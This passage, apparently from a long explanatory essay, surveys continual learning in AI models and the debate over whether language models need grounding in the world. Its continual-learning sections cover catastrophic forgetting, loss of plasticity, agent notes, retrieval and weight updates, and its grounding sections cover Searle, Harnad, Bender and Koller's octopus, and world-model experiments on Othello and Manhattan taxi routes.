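Even a model that had learned everything from the consequences of its own actions would stop learning once developers froze its weights for release. A user could correct the same mistake repeatedly without changing the model. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel calls this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, including ones to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. A human editor might start no better, but would improve by noticing what Patel and the audience liked. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice.

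A model that could learn on the job could be very valuable. Its copies could pool what they learned, so Patel expects that it would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. Developers already have some of the feedback they would need. For example, coding assistants record how often programmers accept their suggestions, as Behdin, Roice and colleagues (2026) note in a position paper on reinforcement learning after release. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel estimates that laboratories use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models.

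A model could keep learning by gradient descent on new experience, but further training can destroy what it learned earlier, and very long training can leave a network barely able to learn.

### How new training erases old skills

The first problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers who trained networks on one task after another demonstrated it in 1989, according to the CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*. Write L_A and L_B for a model's errors on two tasks. The gradient ∇L_A lists how fast the error on task A rises as each weight increases. A training step of size h on task B moves the weights by −h∇L_B, so the error on A changes by about

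ΔL_A ≈ −h (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Practising B also improves A if the dot product is positive, but makes A worse if it is negative, which means the gradients conflict.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error is half the squared difference from the right answer. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2, and task B has the input (1, 0) and the answer 0. The model has learned A with the weights (1, 1). If we then train it only on B, w₁ falls towards 0 and w₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is 0 in task B.

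| Stage | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Partway through B | (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| After learning B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on A and B together | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

A's error grows slowly at first. At (1, 1) the model solves A perfectly, so A's gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change. A first step with h = 0.1 moves w₁ to 0.9 and raises A's error to only 0.005. Once w₁ has fallen to 0.5, the gradients are (−0.5, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 0) for B, and their dot product is −0.25. The formula predicts that another step will add 0.025 to A's error, and the actual increase is 0.026. By the end, the model's error on A is as large as its original error on B.

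This loss was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, but training on B alone never finds them. A large network has far more weight settings that work for both old and new tasks. Size has not solved the problem, though, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

One remedy is to limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a well-known version from 2017, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation. In the example, both weights matter equally for A. If we add a penalty of half the squared distance from (1, 1) while training on B, training settles at (0.5, 1), the second row of the table, where the prediction is off by 0.5 on each task. The penalty preserves half of the old skill but blocks half of the new one, and training still doesn't reach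 (0, 2).

### How a network loses the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can become worse at learning new ones after long training, as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed. The researchers used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, to give a network a long series of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was tested on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a falling score means that the network is learning less well.

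On early tasks the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and at some training settings it did worse. A 2023 preprint of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The same decline occurred across many network designs and training methods. Many of the network's units (its small internal calculators) had gone dormant, and others had become too similar to be of much use.

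This can happen even when the environment stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that developers have also used to align language models with human feedback. With constant floor friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

Continual backpropagation is designed to preserve a network's ability to learn by adding one operation to ordinary gradient descent. The program estimates each unit's usefulness from a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it resets the least useful unit, giving it random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from another reset for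 a while. In one experiment, the program replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. The network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, five at a time, and kept its ability to learn. A standard network without these resets ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. A simple penalty on large weights also helped in many of the tests.

Dohare and colleagues could not afford to repeat the study on a large language model. On a handwriting task, the loss of plasticity was worst in the smallest networks, though even the largest showed some. It may therefore be milder in networks with hundreds of billions of weights, but nobody knows by how much. Sutton, a co-author, told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the 2024 experiments do not show this. The ImageNet test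 never returned to earlier pairs of classes, and the 100-class test kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not interfere.

### Substitutes that leave the weights alone

Developers have mostly worked around these problems by leaving the weights frozen and changing what the model reads.

The simplest substitute is a long context window, because a model can learn a good deal from text that stays in its window. When Patel wrote essays with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that learning in context resembles human learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term".

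A longer context window would let a model keep what it learns in context for longer. A new employee who reads, hears and writes the equivalent of 40,000 tokens each working day would go through 5 million tokens in six months (125 working days), which is five times the window of Claude Fable 5.2. Amodei calls longer windows an engineering problem. The system has to keep a set of intermediate results (the key-value cache) for every token in the window in its chips' fast memory. Models also tend to do worse with windows longer than those they trained on, and training on longer ones costs more. Even a very long window holds only one history, so what the model learns from it doesn't carry over to other users.

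An agent can keep what it learns beyond a single session by writing notes. If it often repairs programs, it can save a short guide to a file, read it before the next repair and revise it afterwards. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies this arrangement. Updating a file takes little compute, has an immediate effect and cannot damage the weights. But a note may omit something that later turns out to matter. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would reverse a hard-won optimisation after condensing its history, because the summary had left out the reason for it. An assistant can also bring up notes where they are irrelevant. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticises Claude's memory for mentioning a user's job search in answers about fruit flies.

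Retrieval allows the store to grow far beyond the window, because the harness searches it and loads only the passages that seem relevant. This works well for facts, but less well when the agent does not know what to search for, and a fixed store of documents never improves with use. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compared fixed retrieval with a memory that also kept verdicts on the agent's past attempts and corrections made afterwards. With Mistral Large, the growing memory raised the success rate on a single attempt to 2.6 times that of fixed retrieval. It also enabled the agent to solve 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. Feedback stored as text can therefore improve a frozen model's performance, though most of those tasks remained unsolved.

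### Ways of changing the weights after release

Replay means mixing old examples into new training. In the two-weight example, replaying task A while learning B leads to the weights (0, 2), which solve both. Replay is the most dependable protection against forgetting, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to process it again, and for a language model that data is a large part of the internet.

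Replay can also make better use of scarce experience. A deployed agent meets each situation only once, because nobody can reset a real customer or market. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background while the agent keeps working. On an adversarial task, updating the weights prepared the agent better for later situations than learning in context did, and the agent forgot less. Replay was critical to learning enough from each experience. This is some of the most direct evidence that weight updates can do something notes cannot, but it comes from one task.

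In periodic fine-tuning, developers collect new data for a while and then train the model again offline. A popular method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 17 million in the original table. A developer can keep a separate addition for each customer and remove it if something goes wrong. *Transformer* compares low-rank adaptation to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

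Fine-tuned models also need testing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends finding what the system cannot do, collecting experience to address it, updating the model offline, and testing it on old and new tasks together before release. The tests let developers see what the model has forgotten before users do. However, the model learns nothing between updates, and a lesson that matters in only one office may never be included in the training data.

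Weight updates during use would remove the delay. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a large frozen model, and the small network adjusts its own weights whenever something surprising happens. A later Google approach, Nested Learning, divides a model into parts that change at different speeds, with the deepest parts almost fixed. The brain does something similar: the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, and the neocortex changes slowly. Google's prototype, called Hope, beat a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense. Gabe Goodhart of IBM judged that it does not resolve forgetting, although spreading updates over several timescales can reduce it. At least one start-up, Engram, is betting on this route. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its co-founder Jessy Lin says that the main obstacle to making models more useful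 is understanding new contexts, not raw intelligence, and that this understanding belongs in the weights. (Engram sells this, so its founders have an interest in the diagnosis.)

Developers also have reasons unrelated to learning for keeping weights fixed. If every conversation changed a shared model, a group of users could teach it to be racist for everybody. If each user had a separate version, nobody could be sure that a model that worked yesterday would work today. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, warns that many methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single model that does not change. A laboratory with a working method for continual learning might therefore be slow to release it.

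### What deployed systems do at the end of 2026

The leading agents learn by saving notes, while their weights stay fixed. Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have set procedures for saving memories and reusable skills, and let the model choose some of what to save. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes this learning as "entirely explicit", in the form of text files that the harness puts into the context.

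The CLE Team measured how well such agents do. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent had to pass one assignment to unlock the next. In one series, a chip engineer lists the fixes that an old processor design needs, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice to customers. Each assignment draws on the earlier ones. The agents' weights stayed frozen, but their notes carried over from task to task.

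The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 assignments when it could submit once. When it could revise each failed assignment once after being told roughly what was wrong, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, this second chance added a median of 5.3 percentage points. (The exam did not include Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current systems may score higher.)

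These scores are weaker evidence of learning than the exam's name suggests. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and missing any one fails the assignment. An agent that met each criterion independently 97% of the time would pass only about 44% of such assignments, even if it had learned perfectly from the earlier ones. The pattern over the five steps is also ambiguous. With one submission per assignment, Opus 5 passed 79% of the first assignments and 62%, 76%, 67% and 80% of those it unlocked at the four later steps. An agent that was learning could hold steady like this as the work became more demanding, but so could one that was not, because the tasks in which an agent reaches the last step tend to be those it finds easier. The CLE Team points out that isolating the effect of notes would require a second run that erased them before each task.

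The comparison between harnesses is more informative. The CLE Team ran the same six models in two harnesses, and with the second submission the average pass rate was 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. All six models did better in Hermes-Agent. As in ARC Prize's puzzle games, the software around a frozen model made a large difference, though the two harnesses differ in more than how they keep notes.

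It is less clear how well notes work when the job changes. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) observes that agents that rewrite their own harness had shown large gains on tests that stay within one unchanging field. Such tests leave out the old worry that learning a new task will displace an earlier one. A file of notes is not subject to catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense, but an agent that edits its instructions to suit new work can still make them worse for earlier work.

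### The dispute over how hard the problem is

Patel predicted in 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear, because models could do many of the subtasks but could not build up context the way employees do. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the lack of this ability is a major bottleneck. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that is right, updating a model's weights after training would not be enough, because the model would still learn too little from each experience.

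Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. Amodei said in 2025 that the company had evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas forecast that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the forecast has not come true in the sense that Patel cares about. Agents keep better notes than they did in 2025, but the leading products that the CLE Team was testing in October 2026 still had fixed weights, and the best of them passed fewer than half of the assignments. If "satisfying" means that notes are good enough for many users, Douglas was partly right, especially about programming.

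Amodei's own forecast had been less definite. In February 2026 he told Patel there was "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning in context might be enough without it. His main evidence was that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code, and few complain that the model lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the whole codebase at the start. Patel replied that programming is unusual in having such an external memory. Amodei answered that it shows context can replace months of learning when the knowledge is written down. Both are right about programming, so their disagreement is about how much of the knowledge used in other jobs is written down or could be.

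Amodei thought a capable enough system could do the work of Patel's video editors by watching his earlier episodes, reading the audience's comments, studying past edits and asking his staff questions. Patel does not think this scales. In his 2026 essay he argues that the cache that holds all this context cannot grow forever, and that people compress experience as they learn, which helps them generalise. He adds that some skills, such as winning court cases or elections, can't be practised often enough for the reinforcement learning that AI labs now do.

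Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel's rough timeline but thinks the gap in continual learning between people and AI systems is one of degree. In his reply to the 2025 essay, he suggests that people learn on the job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and changing their behaviour, much as reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. AI systems are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from one event, but they are improving at both. He also thinks that other problems, such as confusion and poor planning, limit current systems more than weak continual learning does on most useful tasks.

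Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, gives it even odds by the end of 2028, partly because he expects AI to speed up AI research. He imagines developers fine-tuning on data from the field every week, then every day, until someone finds a more elegant method. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he adds that a model could learn a job faster than a person by pooling data from thousands of copies, even if each copy learned slowly. He concedes that this would not work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. Patel also expects gradual progress, and predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026 but that matching people could take another five to ten years.

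### Whether notes and a long context are already continual learning

Some people object that the problem is already solved, or nearly so, because an agent with good notes and a long window does learn from experience. The definition supports them. The CLE Team describes a learner by its weights θ and its saved state s, which includes memories and skills, and by an update rule that turns new experience e into new versions of both:

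(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

This rule does not require θ to change. If the notes improve later work without harming earlier abilities, the whole system has learned continually. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, AI systems with good enough context windows and retrieval might not need weight updates in practice.

Patel's best-known reply is an analogy with learning the saxophone. A student tries to play once, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries in turn. No set of instructions would ever produce a saxophonist. The analogy somewhat understates what notes can do, because each new student is a beginner, whereas a language model starts every session with a great deal of skill. Notes could also contain more than instructions. Patel's writing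 assistant became useful after it had seen four of his rewritten paragraphs, and a harness could save those paragraphs and load them the next day. A hundred such sessions of 3,000 tokens each would fill less than a third of a million-token window.

The objection seems right for Patel's essays, and Greenblatt thinks that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks. The objection is weaker when the experience is too long to reload and nobody knows in advance which part will matter. A person who has edited two hundred episodes does not remember most of the decisions but has better judgment because of them. An agent would have to find the right old decisions each time or write down a rule that covers them, and Claude Code's lost optimisation shows how a summary can fail at this. Gradient descent can in principle extract such a rule without anyone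 putting it into words.

A plain log of events is only memory under Henning's distinction between memory and learning. But if an agent revises a written guide after each failure, and the guide improves its work on a task it has never seen, the agent has learned. *Learning on the Job* shows some learning of this kind, while the results of Fallah and colleagues suggest that weight updates can do better. Laboratories would probably keep written notes even if weight updates worked well, because a person can read, correct or delete a note, and nobody can yet do that reliably with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

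## Grounded semantics: whether words must be tied to the world

An agent's notes are useful only if the words in them connect to something. When an assistant saves the line "the client dislikes phone calls", the line helps later because "client" refers to a person and "phone calls" to an activity. But the assistant learned both terms mostly from text, and the note is more text. Some philosophers and linguists think that a system trained this way means nothing by its words because it lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. If they are right, grounding could be what current AI is missing. Or their point may only be about the word "meaning" and have no bearing on what a system can do.

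### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. A rulebook lists which characters to send back, going only by the shapes of the characters that came in, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs:

1. The person does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
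2. The person does not understand Chinese.
3. So a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running the program.

Critics usually accept both premises but reject an unstated assumption, that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. They reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and records might understand it, just as a brain understands things although no single neuron does.

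In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the narrower question of how symbols could get their meaning at all. He imagined having to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition would lead only to more characters. Cryptologists can do something like this with ancient scripts because they already speak a language and know the world. Someone learning a first language this way would never get off what Harnad calls the "symbol/symbol merry-go-round".

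1. A pure symbol system connects its symbols only to other symbols.
2. Connections among meaningless symbols cannot make any of them meaningful.
3. So whatever meaning the symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.

Harnad's remedy was to tie some of the symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. From these it would learn the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to those features. It could then learn other words from definitions, such as "zebra" from a description if it already recognised horses and stripes. Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to learning such features. He also argued that they are not symbol systems in the strict sense, because their states do not combine under explicit rules. His 1990 criticism therefore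 applied to hand-written programs, and extending the problem to language models takes a further argument.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supplied one. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Small talk goes well. Then the speaker describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" Finally a bear attacks, the speaker asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. The premises are:

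1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms (such as marks or sounds) and something outside language, in particular what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. So such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Different critics deny each of these three premises.

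### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. "Justice" refers to no object and "aphid-sized accordion" refers to nothing at all, but people understand both. People also know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one. They would accept a stamp made of clear glass, or an electronic tag inside the envelope, as long as someone pays for it and it gets the letter delivered. In this account, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in how it relates to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains much information about such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it.

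Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to an object as one optional part of a word's role. On their view, a text-only model would have part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people had part of the meaning of "water" before chemists knew its composition.

The main objection is that the same network of relations could fit many different worlds, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Suppose a model has learned only which of the four compass words are neighbours and which are opposites. There are eight ways to match the words to the real directions while keeping these relations intact (four rotations, and a mirror image of each), and the relations alone don't determine which is correct. But if we tie "north" to the correct direction, only two matchings remain, and if we also tie "east", only one does. The objection is correct, but a learner that already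 has the relations may need very little contact with the world to answer it.

An experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe supports this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few colour names with their numerical screen codes, and it then produced good codes for other colour names. It may have seen some of the answers in pretraining, since web pages contain many colour codes. Prior exposure is less likely to explain its success on a second task, in which it learned a few direction words on a small grid and then applied others correctly, even after the researchers rotated the grid.

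### Reference through training and through other speakers

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an internal state must be linked to the world to be about anything. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: links from a word to the thing it names, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to an understanding shared with another speaker, and to a database of facts. Only the first connects a representation to the world, since the others connect one representation to another. Their vector grounding problem is how the internal states of a language model, which are long lists of numbers (vectors), could have a link of the first kind.

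Their answer draws on theories of how brain states come to be about things. On these theories, a state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must have come to use the state because of that information, through evolution or learning. This history makes error possible. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge, but smoke without fire is not an error.

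Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human ratings gives some language models the right kind of history, because raters reward accurate answers and so training preserves internal states that track the facts. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models achieve this in limited domains without ratings. The argument is weaker where training only teaches a model to match its raters' taste. It is stronger for models that learn to program by trial and error, because the states that survive training are those that helped to predict or control a real program.

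Another reply is that the training text does not consist of bare forms. You can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having seen either, because you belong to a community whose use of those names goes back to people who did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models trained on that community's writings may inherit reference in a similar way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that this does not explain how a model must be organised internally for inherited reference to guide its behaviour. This matters because a tape recorder also reproduces words with a long history, yet few people think it refers to anything.

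*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same dependence less favourably, saying that language models get around the grounding problem by using text to which people have already given meaning. That meaning may be enough for any subject people have written about, but it is less clear that it would help with the coconut catapult, which is new and which only its inventor has described.

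### What a model builds from sequences alone

The remaining premise, that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other, can be tested by experiment. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested it with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip the discs they trap. They trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares such as C4, and never gave it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still 0.02%.

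They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. Its error rate was 1.7%, against 26.2% for the same method on an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity until the probe's prediction for one square changed to a different disc, then checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to match. Judged against the altered board, the model's list of legal moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

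Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe can read the board if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board features with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. The features were very similar across models.

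Making legal moves is only weak evidence that a model has a coherent picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore propose a stricter test called compression. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation allow the same continuations, so a model with a coherent picture of the world should accept the same continuations after both.

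They applied the test to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". On new trips, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time, but its compression score was only 0.10 out of 1. A model trained on shortest routes with some random variation in street lengths scored 0.05, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

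This matters in practice when a route requires a detour. The researchers tested detours by replacing the model's move, at random points, with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 1% of moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. The share was 6% when they replaced 10% of moves, and zero at 50%. The random-walk model was far more robust, with 51% of its routes still valid when they replaced 75% of its moves.

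Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal states and found a good map after all. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the model's internal representation of that position. In 200 test cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time after this edit, 8% of the time when they inserted the code for a random intersection instead, and never when they made no edit.

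At least some of the model's mistakes came from losing its place on the map. It packs the codes for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so the codes overlap. On unusually long trips, the signal for the current position weakens, and the code for a wrong intersection can take over. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The gain was modest, so either losing its place explains only some of the failures or the repair was incomplete. The network's shape also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains from adding layers and almost none from making them wider. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a deep model of this type with about 88 million weights completed 77.5% of detour trips, more than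 the original model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

The two models trained on shortest routes did lack a map. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. The amount of data probably does not explain the difference, because one of these models trained on 1.7 billion tokens, over a third as many as the random-walk model. Random walks go down streets that an efficient driver avoids, and the shortest-route models seem to have needed that variety. None of the models had any contact with Manhattan, so lack of contact cannot explain why some learned the map and others did not.

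All of these networks are small and trained on a single task. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it often treated two sets of clues differently even when they allowed the same seatings, so it scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

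### Senses, a body and causal contact

People who say that AI needs grounding may be asking for sensory input, for a body that can act, or for causal contact with the things the system describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to distinguish these requirements. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a model trained to continue such recordings from millions of people. The model would have richer sensory data than any current system but, like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

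A simple test for causal contact with something is whether the system's state would change if that thing changed. If a bridge closes today, a frozen language model will be unaffected until somebody writes about the closure and the text reaches its context window. A model connected to a camera on the bridge will receive different input at once.

| System | Sensory input | A body that acts | Causal contact with what it describes |
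|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | None | None | Only through what people wrote |
| Multimodal model | Images, and in some cases sound and video | None | Direct with whatever a live camera or microphone is recording, otherwise through records |
| Software agent | Text and often screenshots | No physical body, but it can change files, programs and websites | Direct for software, mostly indirect for everything else |
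| Robot or driverless car | Cameras and other sensors | Yes | Direct for its surroundings |

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would not count the images that multimodal models receive as real perception. They call this access derivative because the model receives processed inputs and does not explore its surroundings. That description is fair for a model that answers questions about a photograph, but less so for one that chooses where to point a camera. The objection is therefore about action, which falls under the claim that AI needs a body.

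Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, found that models can learn to connect words with the environment without being trained specifically to do so. In the middle layers, parts of the network gather information about the environment and use it to predict the next word. This happened in transformers and state-space models, but not in one-directional LSTMs, an older type of network. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, this link is still between two representations inside the model. It amounts to contact with the world only if the information comes from the real environment.

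In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a body is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They reason that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees forms a continuum with human abilities. This is weak evidence that a body is necessary. Every agreed example is also made of living cells, but that does not show that intelligence requires cells. Driverless cars fit the suggestion that a body may not be enough, since they have sensors, move about and respond to real streets without being generally intelligent. Requiring a body no longer rules out all current methods, because Meta's V-JEPA 2 has controlled robot arms.

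Fellous and colleagues give a better reason for wanting a body, which is that an agent that acts gets useful rewards and learns to predict the consequences of its actions. An agent can also get this benefit in software, because it comes from acting and seeing the results, as in Sutton's argument against imitation. Fellous and colleagues count simulated systems as embodied if they have sensors, can act on their surroundings and keep an identity over time. A coding agent meets most of this definition, though its identity over time may consist only of saved notes.

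Research on children suggests that sensory input by itself teaches less than one might expect. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television supplied pictures and sound but no interaction. (The experiment concerns how infants learn, and a machine that reads billions of pages may not need the same help.)

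### Whether missing grounding predicts a failure

The octopus argument made predictions. In December 2019, Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into a public demonstration of GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that language models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. The working electronic devices that Anthropic credits to its newest model go well beyond plausible replies.

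Bender and Koller can reply that their argument covers only systems trained purely on form. They grant that a model could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text. They also accept that a model could get partial grounding from public code if it could recognise unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. Current models train on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the 2020 conclusion does not apply to them. But ordinary web text contains many similar clues, such as recipes followed by comments on how the cake turned out. If these also count as grounding, even GPT-3 was not trained purely on form, and the argument applies only to a kind of system that nobody has built.

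Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no paired examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that the result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who responds to every success in this way has turned a prediction into a definition of understanding, and no system's success or failure could count for or against it.

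Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model may miss sarcasm in a transcript, or read the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, because it lacks the speaker's tone of voice and expression. But a person reading the transcript lacks them too. A fair test of the claim would give people and models the same transcript, and then the same recording. If models did worse on both, missing sensory input could not be the whole explanation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite evidence that recent models have improved at recognising sarcasm but typically remain below human level and do worse on noisy, real-world language.

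The octopus story suggests a better experiment. An engineer would invent a device that has never appeared in print and write instructions for building it. One model would read the instructions, a second would also receive photographs of the parts, and a third would control a robot and could try things out. People would face the same three conditions. If missing grounding is a serious gap, the text-only model should do much worse than people given only the same instructions, and the photographs and robot should help models more than they help people. If text already supplies most of the relations, a few photographs should be enough to eliminate the difference, as a couple of fixed directions were enough for the compass words.

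Searle's argument gives no reason to expect a system to fail such a test, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument may still be right about understanding. But the definitions of AGI in terms of paid work, tested abilities or efficient learning all concern what a system can do, and a system could meet any of them even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense.

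The failures that most need explaining also occur where agents are best grounded. An agent that repeats an experiment it had already ruled out, or reverses an optimisation in a program, has direct causal contact with everything the task involves, because it can open, change and run the files and code. Missing contact with the world is a more plausible cause of failure in physical work, such as repairing a pipe, where much of what a plumber knows has never been written down.

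## Procedural knowledge and the efficient learning of new skills

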